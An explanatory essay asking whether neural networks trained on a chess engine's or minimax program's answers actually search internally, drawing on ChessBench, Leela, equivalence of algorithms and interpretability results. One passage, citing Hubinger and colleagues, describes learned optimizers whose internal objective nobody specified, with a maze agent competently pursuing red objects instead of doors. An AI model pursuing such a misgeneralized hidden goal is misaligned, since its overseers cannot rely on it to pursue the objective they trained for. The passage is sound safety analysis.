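# Why matching a search algorithm's input-output behavior does not fix the algorithm a network implements

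## Networks trained on the answers of a search algorithm

A search algorithm generates possible future states, evaluates them and chooses an action based on the results. Chess engines are the best-known example. A neural network is a long calculation whose details come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Since the late 2010s, researchers have combined the two by having a search algorithm label millions of positions with its answers, then adjusting a network until its outputs are close to those labels. Some of these networks play chess as well as strong human players without a search program running alongside them.

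Measuring how closely such a network matches the labels is easy, but finding out how it computes its answers is much harder. It could be running a search of its own, applying rules of thumb, using a formula, or relying on something close to a list of stored cases, and all of these can give the same answers on the training positions.

### How a search algorithm picks a move

Some games are small enough to work through by hand. In one, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap of *n*, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The *state* of this game is the number of counters left and whose turn it is. For a chess state, Helmert (2026) lists more components in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*: the configuration of the pieces, the side to move, and the rights to castle and to capture en passant (two special moves that depend on earlier play). A move turns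 one state into another. A *policy* assigns a move to every state.

The textbook search method for two-player games is *minimax*. In the version described in lecture slides from UC Irvine, the program generates every line of play to its end, scores the final positions (say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and carries the scores back toward the start. A position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, since minimax assumes the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. At the start, the program plays the move with the highest score.

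With five counters, the program has three moves to compare. If it takes two or three, the opponent takes all the remaining counters and wins, so those moves score −1. If it takes one, the opponent faces four and must leave one, two or three, which the program then takes to win. That move scores +1, so the program chooses it. Gupta (2012), in *Notes on Combinatorial Games*, does the same analysis starting from the smallest heaps. The player to move wins at once with one, two or three counters, and loses with four.

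Chess is far too big for full minimax, which Brown University's *Adversarial Search* describes as intractable for most interesting games. Practical programs therefore stop at some depth or time limit and apply an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good the position is for each side. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, broadly works this way. Its tree search uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves already shown to be worse than an alternative, and a small, fast neural network evaluates positions.

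Chess engines differ mainly in how they search and how they evaluate positions, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). The main alternative to Stockfish's method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, used by DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source re-creation, Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's search works. One output of a neural network gives each move a prior, an initial estimate of how much attention it deserves. Another output predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search visits moves more often if they have a higher prior or better predicted results, and when it stops, Leela plays the most-visited move.

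### How a network learns a teacher's answers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which for chess encodes the position, and passes it through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the results. The weights are the network's *parameters*. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. In an ordinary chess network, every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however complicated the position is.

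Training sets the parameters. For each example an optimization procedure compares the output with the label, computes a number that measures the error (the *loss*), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The search algorithm that supplied the labels is the *teacher*, and what the network has to output is the *imitation target*. If the target is the teacher's move *a* in state *s*, a common choice of loss is

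−log P(*a* | *s*),

where P is the probability that the network gives to that move. The loss is zero when the network puts all its probability on the teacher's move, and about 0.69 when it puts half there. Only the teacher's answer enters the formula. The lines of play that the teacher generated do not appear in it, and neither does their number or their order.

A *policy network* maps a position to probabilities over moves, so a program can play from it with one forward pass by taking the most probable move. A *value network* maps a position to an estimate of the outcome, so a program that plays from it needs a forward pass for each legal move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this procedure as emulating a search of depth 1. The small program around the network compares the moves, so the comparison is not evidence of what happens inside a single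 pass.

Leela trains one network to produce both a policy and a value, using games that the engine plays against itself. The policy output is trained to match the share of visits that each move received in the search, and the value output to match the final result of the game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trains a new network on a fixed set of these games. This kind of training, usually called *distillation*, supplies only positions and answers. The network may still acquire some of the teacher's procedure, as the word suggests.

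### One function, several algorithms

A *function* pairs each input with an output, and an *algorithm* is a series of steps that produces those outputs. The heap of counters is an example of how very different algorithms can compute the same function.

Suppose three programs play this game. The first runs full minimax and takes one counter whenever all its moves score the same. The second divides the heap size *n* by 4 and takes the remainder, or one counter if the remainder is 0. The third is a lookup table that contains the minimax program's answers for heaps of 1 to 20 and takes one counter from any larger heap. All three make the same move for every heap up to 20. The table's default is also correct at 21, but it is wrong at 22, where the winning move is to take two.

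| Counters in the heap | Minimax search | Rule (*n* mod 4, or 1) | 20-entry table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
| 23 | 3 | 3 | **1** |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is wrong for half of all heaps larger than 20, those that leave a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by four. The search and the rule agree on every heap. The teaching site NZ Maths explains that a player who leaves a multiple of four can respond to a move of *x* counters by taking 4 − *x*, which leaves a multiple of four again, and so on down to zero. Any other heap therefore has exactly one winning move, which is to take the remainder, and minimax finds it. Every move from a multiple of four loses, so the tie-break makes the search take one counter, as the rule does.

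The steps, though, have almost nothing in common. On a heap of 20, a minimax program that keeps no record of the positions it has scored evaluates 266,079 positions, counting repeats, while the rule does one division. An observer couldn't tell from a list of moves, however long, which of the two had produced it, though timing them might reveal the difference. A network with a perfect score on the first twenty heaps might still compute the wrong function, as the table does. Even if it computes the right function, that doesn't establish which algorithm it uses.

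This matters in practice because the algorithm determines what happens on inputs that nobody has checked; anyone who mistook the table for the rule would lose money at 22. It also affects what a network's choices aim at. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They treat this as a matter of internal structure, not input-output behavior. A programmer who writes a search also chooses the criterion for ranking what it finds. When training produces a search inside a network, nobody specifies the criterion, which is whatever happened to give good results in training. In a hypothetical example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every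 door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned the second criterion would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. They concede that the conditions under which training produces such optimizers are very poorly understood.

### ChessBench

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale attempt to copy a chess engine in this way. It introduced ChessBench, a dataset and a family of networks produced at Google DeepMind. The researchers downloaded 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every distinct position, at 50 milliseconds a move. This yielded 15.3 billion values for about 530 million positions. The evaluations would have taken 8,864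 days, or roughly 24 years, if run one after another.

Each value is an estimated chance of winning. Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts them:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

A one-pawn advantage gets a label of about 59%. If Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the label is 100%, however many moves the mate takes.

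The largest network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Its input is a position together with one legal move. Its output is a probability distribution over 128 equal slices of the scale from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and takes the one with the highest expected value. (The dataset also holds values for whole positions and Stockfish's preferred moves, which can serve as targets instead.)

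In a tournament among engines and networks, the 270M network reached an Elo rating of 2299, against 2711 for its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move. By the standard Elo formula, a player 412 points behind is expected to score about 9 points in 100 games. On 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a solution counts only if the whole sequence of moves is right, the network solved 95.4% and the teacher 99.8%, which means the network failed about 460 puzzles and the teacher about 20. Monroe and colleagues ran the same network on the same puzzles and got 94.2%.

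The network's rating was much higher against humans in fast games on Lichess, at 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because ratings depend heavily on the pool of opponents, online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings at equal strength, and nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. Their objection seems right, and the tournament figure is the better guide because it rates the network and its teacher on the same scale.

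The games on Lichess also contain a little real search. Because every forced mate carries the same label, the network had no basis for preferring a quick win to a slow one, and it sometimes played aimlessly in won positions until it drew or even lost. To fix this, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five best moves whenever all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The masters recruited to study the games noticed that most losses to other engines resulted from a single tactical blunder. A few moves of accurate search would catch many such errors, though people who plainly do think ahead make them too.

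Later networks play better. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows the ChessBench recipe but uses the newer Stockfish 17 as teacher. The strongest network in *Chessformer*, which has 191 million parameters and was trained on Leela's search, reached 2374 with one forward pass per position and 2466 with one per legal move, on a scale that sets the ChessBench network at 2299. Miłosz and colleagues argue that the method itself is limited, because the share of visits a move receives in a search is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that does not search afterwards, and because such a player also ends up in positions that are rare in the teacher's games.

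From the ChessBench results, Ruoss and colleagues conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm "can indeed be distilled into large transformers". Their main reason is that the network does well on positions absent from its training data, which counts against memorization. But they measured only the network's answers, using ratings, puzzle solutions, and agreement with Stockfish's ranking of moves. These results show that the network approximates Stockfish's function, though the tournament shows a clear gap. A large set of good heuristics, rules that derive an answer from the features of a position without generating any future ones, could in principle earn the same scores, so the results do not establish that the network uses anything like Stockfish's algorithm.

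## What would count as search inside a network

A network that only approximates Stockfish's function cannot be running Stockfish's exact algorithm, but it could still be searching another way. Whether it is depends on how closely one looks at the network and which features a procedure needs to count as a search.

### Levels of description

One machine can have several true descriptions, which David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, sorted into levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four levels, but the three-level version from his 1982 book is the one in general use. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps it takes and the form in which it holds information, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a chess network,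 the computational level is the mapping from positions to good moves, the implementation level is a huge number of multiplications and additions on a chip, and a claim that the network searches belongs to the algorithmic level.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks are an odd case, because researchers know essentially everything about the bottom level but still don't know which algorithm is at work. Researchers can read all the weights and calculate all the *activations* (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if the intermediate values it predicts also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Tournament results and puzzle scores are evidence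 only about behavioral faithfulness.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists met this problem earlier, when they tried to work out how people think from what people do. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from another philosopher, Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this computes

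(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

A second program computes the same product but then adds 2*n* − *n* instead of *n*. Both programs give the same output for every number, such as 727 for 7. (Someone who had tried only 1 to 5 would probably have guessed that the computer repeats its input.) Flanagan was willing to accept either program as an explanation of the computer's behavior. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses, since they imply different states between input and output. Only the second program has to compute 2*n*.

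Two programs are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Strong equivalence*, in the sense Buller takes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, also requires their intermediate states to match. Each state the first program passes through must have exactly one counterpart in the second, and whenever the first moves from one state to another, the second must move between their counterparts.

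That leaves open what counts as a state. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, treats this as one of the hardest problems in modeling thought. Any description of a process takes some operations as basic and leaves out whatever happens inside them. Pylyshyn cites a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving, that if the basic operations are too large, the essential work may happen inside one of them. If they are too small, each step looks arbitrary, because the plan that explains it exists only at a higher level. Both mistakes are easy to make with a network. Treating the whole forward pass as one operation leaves only the input and the output to examine. A list of multiplications contains no moves or positions, so it would not reveal a search even if the network performed one.

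Pylyshyn argues that finding an intermediate state shows that an operation has parts, but that failing to find one shows little, since a cleverer investigator might find it. Psychologists can also time their subjects, and he counts reaction times among the main indicators of whether a model and a person go through comparable processes. Timing an ordinary chess network doesn't provide similar evidence, because every forward pass goes through the same number of layers.

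### Why "the same algorithm" has no fixed meaning

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no rule for sorting all programs into groups, one for each algorithm, can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

People disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With 21 and 6, one version divides 21 by 6, keeps the remainder 3, finds that 3 divides 6 exactly and returns 3. Another subtracts 6 from 21 three times to reach 3, then subtracts 3 from 6 and stops because the two numbers are equal. Euclid described the subtraction version, yet most mathematicians give the division version when asked for Euclid's algorithm. But on a very simple computer that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions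 become the same program.

Whether two programs count as running the same algorithm also depends on why we are comparing them. Suppose a program has to apply one procedure to the output of another. It can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes memory, or recompute each character when needed, which is slower but saves memory. A programmer who is short of memory would consider these different algorithms, while one with plenty of time and memory might consider the choice a detail.

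The third difficulty is the most relevant to lookup tables. Blass and colleagues describe 63 yes-or-no questions arranged as a tree, where each answer determines which question comes next. One program follows the tree and reaches a result after six questions. Another gets all 63 answers at once and looks up the combination in a table with 2⁶³ rows, about nine billion billion. A series of programs connects the two. Program *k* gets the answers to the first *k* questions together, uses a table of 2*ᵏ* rows to find how far down the tree they lead, and follows the tree from there. The first program is the case *k* = 1, and the second is *k* = 63. Adding one to *k* looks like a change in bookkeeping, but 62 such changes turn the first program into the second. If neighbors in the series always count as the same algorithm, then so must these two programs, even though they look like different algorithms.

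One response is to measure a distance between programs instead of sorting them into groups. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers chains of rewriting rules that lead from one program to the other, where each rule must preserve what every program computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the chain, minimized over all such chains. Doubrovinski proves that for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate these distances even roughly, so the measure is not a practical test. It also seems to be the wrong measure for networks. Because only the most complex rule counts, a long chain of simple rules gives a small distance. The walk and the table in the last example would therefore be close together, despite the enormous difference in what they store.

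Whether two algorithms count as equivalent depends on who is comparing them, as Gurevich and Huggins (1998) say in the title of their paper, "Equivalence Is in the Eye of the Beholder." Someone who wants to predict a chess network's moves in unfamiliar positions can ignore many details, such as the order in which it considers moves, but can less easily ignore whether it works out the consequences of those moves.

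### Four conditions for internal search

With that purpose in mind, a network searches on a given input if, during the forward pass:

1. its activations represent future states, which in chess are positions not yet on the board;
2. a transition rule produces those states, by applying moves to the current position or to states it has already produced;
3. the network evaluates at least two alternatives by way of the states they lead to;
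4. its choice depends causally on how those evaluations compare.

Only search during the forward pass counts, so a table whose entries came from an earlier search, such as the table of minimax answers in the counter-taking game, does not count.

The second condition separates a rule from a memory of common continuations. A network that has met a certain checkmating pattern thousands of times might represent the final move as soon as it detects the pattern, without working out the positions in between. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the network would do in other positions. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, includes a similar requirement in his account of what it means to implement a computation. The system must reliably go from each state to the right next state, including in situations that never arise. In his example of a two-floor elevator, the elevator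 must go to the second floor whenever the door is closed on the first floor and someone presses the "up" button, so one successful trip is not enough. A network with a transition rule for knights should likewise produce the right position when a knight stands on an unusual square. We can't expect training to produce perfect reliability, so in practice a network will meet this condition to some degree.

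The words "by way of the states they lead to" are essential to the third condition because even picking a policy network's most probable move involves comparing moves. A heuristic such as "capture the most valuable piece" also compares moves, but it does not use the position after the capture.

The fourth condition is needed because a network might also represent future positions without using them. The direct test is to alter the network's internal evaluation of one alternative and see whether its choice changes accordingly. This test can miss a real search in an easy position, where heuristics may favor the same move so strongly that the network chooses it anyway. Positions where the heuristics favor the wrong move are more informative.

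| Candidate algorithm | Represents future states | Produces them with a transition rule | Evaluates alternatives through them | Chooses by that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No |
| Heuristic | No | No | No | No |
| Closed formula | No | No | No | No |
| One-line look-ahead | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Depth-limited search | Yes | Yes | Yes, with estimates | Yes |
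| Full search | Yes | Yes | Yes, with final results | Yes |

The conditions do not separate the first three candidates, which differ in how they treat new inputs, as the table and the remainder rule did with larger heaps of counters. A heuristic falls between the table and the remainder rule, because it has a rule that is sometimes wrong. Depth-limited and full search meet the same conditions and differ only in the kind of evaluation they use.

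One-line look-ahead is hard to classify because it uses a single sequence of moves to choose a move but does not compare that sequence with any other. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner, who studied Leela's network with several colleagues, says that they would ideally have found a clear search tree but settled for something broader. By their definition, a network looks ahead if it represents moves that it is likely to make a little later and uses them to decide on its current move. He says that a network would qualify if it started from an attractive checkmate and prepared for it, or if it considered several moves and judged each by what could follow. Only the second procedure meets the third condition, and Jenner says that their work does not distinguish between the two.

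### Is there a line between a table and a search?

Jenner and a critic of his conclusions later argued online about whether it makes sense to ask if Leela is on the pattern-recognition or the search side of a line. The critic distinguished look-ahead from search, which he defined as deliberately going through possible outcomes. In his view, a system that relies on pattern recognition improves by storing more and more knowledge, while a search algorithm needs much less of it. If training moves a network from pattern recognition toward search, the network should at some point start replacing stored knowledge with a general procedure. Something like this happens in small experiments, where a network first memorizes its examples and, after much more training, switches to a general rule (researchers call this *grokking*). The critic doubted that it had happened in Leela.

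Jenner had in mind a different scale, running from a literal lookup table to a brute-force tree search with no heuristics, and he did not expect training to move along it. He thought Leela was far from both ends, and he could not see a turning point between them, because the need for stored knowledge starts to fall with the first step away from a lookup table. He therefore avoided saying how much of Leela's play is "pattern recognition" and how much is "reasoning". He did not know what it would mean to put the network on either side, so he argued only that it has a particular internal structure. He granted that the question is more compelling to anyone who believes in a sharp line. He also guessed that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, so on the critic's scale he would have put Leela on the same side as the critic did.

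A program for the counter-taking game with heaps of up to 20 could search *d* moves ahead and then look up the remaining heap in a table. With *d* = 0, it is a pure table with 20 entries. Every move takes at least one counter, so each further move of search makes one more entry unnecessary, and at *d* = 20 the program needs no table. The stored knowledge shrinks steadily, as Jenner says, with no turning point. But the program goes from meeting none of the four conditions at *d* = 0 to meeting all four at *d* = 1, where it generates the heaps it could leave, looks up a value for each and picks the best.

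So no search and some search differ in kind, and the critic is right to ask whether a network searches at all. But the answer may not tell us much. At *d* = 1 the program still gets nearly all its information from 19 stored entries, and outside the range of its table it would fail almost as quickly as the pure table does. How far a network searches, and how much it relies on stored knowledge when it stops searching, matter at least as much as whether it searches. Jenner's choice to argue for specific structures therefore seems sensible, because each of the four conditions is such a structure and evidence can support one without the others.

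### Mixtures

Programmers often combine algorithms. Blass describes alphabetizing exam papers by dividing them into stacks of a few papers, sorting each stack by inspection, and then merging the stacks in pairs. Standard versions of quicksort, a fast sorting method, similarly use a simpler method for small groups of items. Stockfish also combines algorithms, since the small network that evaluates positions at the end of its search does not itself search.

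A trained network could also mix methods in other ways. It might recall a stored reply in a familiar opening and compare two captures in a sharp middlegame. It might also do both in the same position and add the results, so that search changes the move only when the heuristics rate the best moves almost equally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs. Claims that a network searches need the same qualification, because it may search in some classes of positions but not in others.

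Leela may well be such a case. Jenner found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength, and he reports finding no effect in some puzzles. The critic conceded that his own results were compatible with a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps. But he still thought he could rule out calculation accounting for a substantial part of Leela's success, and Jenner disagreed.

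## What matching the answers leaves open

The training loss measures only how far a network's outputs are from the teacher's answers, and it includes none of the four conditions for search. Training on those answers can therefore favor a search over a table or a heuristic only where the search would give a different output.

### Equal outputs mean equal loss

Write *f*(*x*; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input *x*, and *T*(*x*) for the teacher's answer. Training tries to make the average loss small:

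*L*(θ) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*; θ), *T*(*x*))].

Here ℓ measures the error on one input, and E is the average over the training distribution, which specifies how likely each input is to appear in training. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output on every input that can appear in training have equal losses. This holds for any teacher, any error measure and any amount of data.

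Even when two networks match the teacher's answers equally well, training may be more likely to produce one than the other. Many training methods penalize large weights, and all of them start from some initial weights and change them in small steps, which can favor one network. But this preference comes from the training method, not from the teacher's answers.

An observer who judges a network by its answers is in the same position. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidates A and B after seeing some answers are

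P(A | answers) / P(B | answers) = [P(answers | A) / P(answers | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The term in the first bracket is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone thinks a program for the counter-taking game is four times as likely to use the remainder rule as to run minimax. Both methods would take three counters from a heap of 19, so the likelihood ratio for that move is 1 and the odds stay at four to one. The odds would still be four to one after a million more moves. But a single winning move from a heap of 22 would rule out the 20-entry table.

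This calculation compares two fully specified programs. "The network searches" is a much broader hypothesis that covers many possible networks with different functions, and a good match can change its odds against an equally broad alternative. Suppose that, among the networks training might produce, one in a hundred of those that search would play as well as the ChessBench network, but only one in ten thousand of those that rely on heuristics. Playing that well would then multiply the odds that the network searches by 100. Ruoss and colleagues' inference from strong play to a distilled search algorithm requires something like this difference. But these two fractions are invented, and no collection of chess moves could supply the real ones, which depend on how much heuristics can achieve in a network of that size and on what training tends to find.

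### Finite data, rival algorithms and approximate matches

Even a very low loss can fall short of identifying an algorithm in three ways, and more data helps with only some of them.

One gap is that the training data are finite. Suppose a teacher algorithm searches for a route between two marked points in a graph (a set of points, some of which are joined by links), and a network learns to report whether a route exists. With 20 points there are 190 pairs, and each pair either has a link or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁹⁰ possible graphs, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷. A billion training examples would include at most one in 10⁴⁸ of these graphs. A network could get every training example right and still give any answer on the rest.

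Testing on fresh graphs helps less than one might expect. If a network answers correctly on 1,000 fresh random graphs, its error rate on such graphs is probably below 0.3%. But if every 20-point graph is equally likely, the two marked points lack a route in only about one graph in 262,000, because a point is very rarely cut off from the others. A network that always answers "yes" would therefore almost certainly pass the test.

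Even checking all 10⁵⁷ graphs would not show which algorithm the network uses, because different algorithms can give the same answer on every graph. A search starts at one marked point, visits the points linked to it, then the points linked to those, and continues until it reaches the other marked point or runs out of points to visit. Another program puts each point in its own group, goes through the links in any order, and merges the groups at the two ends of each link. It then checks whether the marked points are in the same group. This program also gives the right answer for every graph, but it never follows a route.

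Finally, real networks, including the ChessBench network, match their teachers only approximately. An approximate match is consistent with more algorithms, including rough heuristics that could never reproduce the teacher exactly. Two networks may also have the same average loss but be wrong on a different 5% of positions, a difference that shows up only in their individual answers. Errors can be more informative than successes. For instance, a table should fail mostly on positions it doesn't contain, while a shallow search should miss combinations longer than its search depth, though a set of heuristics might miss those too.

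### Moore's theorem

In 1956, Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart.

Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the experimenter's final list of states and the moves between them might be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Experiments can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no others. For example, a drinks machine that has served coffee a million times might contain a counter that switches it to tea on the next coin.

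The switch to tea requires a machine with enough states to count to a million, so an upper limit on the number of states changes the result. A machine with two states, two inputs and two possible outputs has only 64 possible transition tables, and a finite experiment can work through them. Gill (1965), in *On the Bound to the Memory of a Sequential Machine*, lists the conditions for the general case, following Moore. The experimenter must know a maximum number of states. Every state must be reachable from every other, since otherwise one input might trap the machine in part of its table and hide the rest. And the machine must be in *reduced form*, meaning that no machine with fewer states behaves the same way. The aim is then to find the whole table, apart from the names of the states.

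A neural network has a fixed number of weights, each stored with limited precision, so some limit always exists, though it may be too large to rule anything out. The obstacle is the requirement of reduced form, which removes by assumption the differences that matter here. The minimax program and the remainder rule take the same number of counters from every heap, and if we ignore running time, they have the same reduced form. The experimenter would recover their common behavior without learning which program was in the box. Moore's theorem and its converse are thus both about finite data and don't help distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers.

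### When the function does fix the weights

Behavior can sometimes reveal what is inside a network, because for some networks the complete input-output function determines almost every weight.

These results concern *ReLU networks*, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Take a network with a single unit that computes

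2 × max(0, 3*x* − 6).

The network's output is zero up to *x* = 2 and then rises by 6 whenever *x* rises by 1. Anyone who can try every *x* will find the bend at 2 and the slope of 6, which nearly determine the weights. The only change still possible is to multiply the numbers inside the unit and divide the number outside by the same amount, as in 1 × max(0, 6*x* − 12), which is the same function. In a larger network, the units within a layer can also be reordered. Neither change matters to whether the network is searching, because the network still does the same thing with its parts rescaled or relabeled.

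Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that for some networks the function fixes the weights, apart from rescaling and reordering. Their theorem covers architectures with one output, layers that never get wider from input to output, and at least two units in every layer before the output. Every such architecture has at least one setting of the weights that the function fixes in this sense, if the function is known throughout a continuous region of inputs. (The theorem leaves out some degenerate networks, but almost all networks qualify.) *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which the same holds for any two networks with equal numbers of units in each layer.

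The proofs rely on bends like the one at *x* = 2. In a network with several inputs, the bend from a first-layer unit is a flat fold that runs straight across the input space. Folds from later layers change direction where they cross earlier ones. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this to copy an unknown network. Their procedure queries the network along random lines, finds the points where the slope changes, and fits a flat surface to the fold at each point. If the network still bends along that surface far away, the fold belongs to the first layer. The procedure then works out the next layer's weights from how the other folds bend. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

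Where these theorems apply, two networks of the same architecture cannot compute the same function on a continuous region in fundamentally different ways, because the weights determine every activation. This is an exception to the argument from rival algorithms, but training data alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network implements.

Suppose the training inputs for the single unit were 3, 4 and 5. The outputs would be 6, 12 and 18, which lie on a straight line, so the data would not show the bend. A network that follows the line down to −12 at *x* = 0 would fit just as well. Rolnick and Körding avoid this by choosing their own queries, and they cite earlier work showing that recovery is hard in general when the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

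The problem is worse in chess. A square either holds a knight or it doesn't, so the codes for legal positions are isolated points, and an input between them might represent half a knight. All the legal positions together don't fill even a small continuous region, so a network could match its teacher on every one of them without satisfying the theorem's premise.

The theorems also require an exact match. Phuong and Lampert suggest that far more weight settings may produce nearly the same function than exactly the same one, and that networks used in practice may not resemble the ones in their proof. Rolnick and Körding note that a non-negligible set of networks has extra freedom in its weights. For example, if a second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative constant, it always outputs zero, because first-layer outputs are never below zero. Its outgoing weights can then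 be anything. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) measures such redundancy by counting the independent directions in which the weights can shift slightly without changing the function.

Even if an outsider recovered all of a chess network's weights from its answers, they would only be in the same position as its developers, who know every weight but not the algorithm the network implements.

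### Networks that agree outside and differ inside

Researchers have found such differences in practice, at first in very small networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58, as a clock starts again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that did this by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues call that method the Clock. They found that other networks used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

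The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Each sum has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for 9 and 3 because their midpoint is the center of the clock, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give a weak signal. The networks studied used several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, which corrects most of the errors.

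This weakness also gives the method away. The score for the correct answer is lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite, whereas in the Clock it doesn't depend on the distance between them. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c* are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

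The two methods can choose the same answers, so someone who saw only the final sums would have had no reason to suspect a second method. Their scores differ, however, so this is not an exact case of equal loss. The main comparison also involved two architectures, one with ordinary attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input) and one with attention fixed at a constant. Still, both were trained on the same answers, and Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the training settings and initial weights can also lead to different algorithms.

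He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). These networks read one digit at a time and carry information forward in a few hidden units. There are only 64 such strings, and all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy, so a limited sample of inputs cannot explain any differences between them.

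He and colleagues ran a network on two inputs, replaced the values of some hidden units in one run with those from the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They defined the *circuit size* as the smallest number of units needed for this to work more than 90% of the time. They did the same with language models, exchanging *attention heads*, the components that carry information between words. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Another was to name a country's capital.

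| Networks | Task | Accuracy | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | Odd or even | 100% | 2 units in ten, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small | Missing name | 98.9–99.8% | 3 heads |
| Five retrained versions of GPT-2 small | Missing name | 98.9–99.8% | 2 heads in each |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Capitals | At least 99.9% | 2 heads |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 3 billion parameters | Capitals | At least 99.9% | 3 heads in each |

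The five retrained versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, differed only in the random seed, which determines details such as the initial weights. All five needed two heads at the 90% threshold, but at 95% some needed two and some three. A small difference in how well the best pair works can thus look like a qualitative difference. During the second half of its training, one model went from needing two heads to three and back at the 95% threshold, while its accuracy barely changed.

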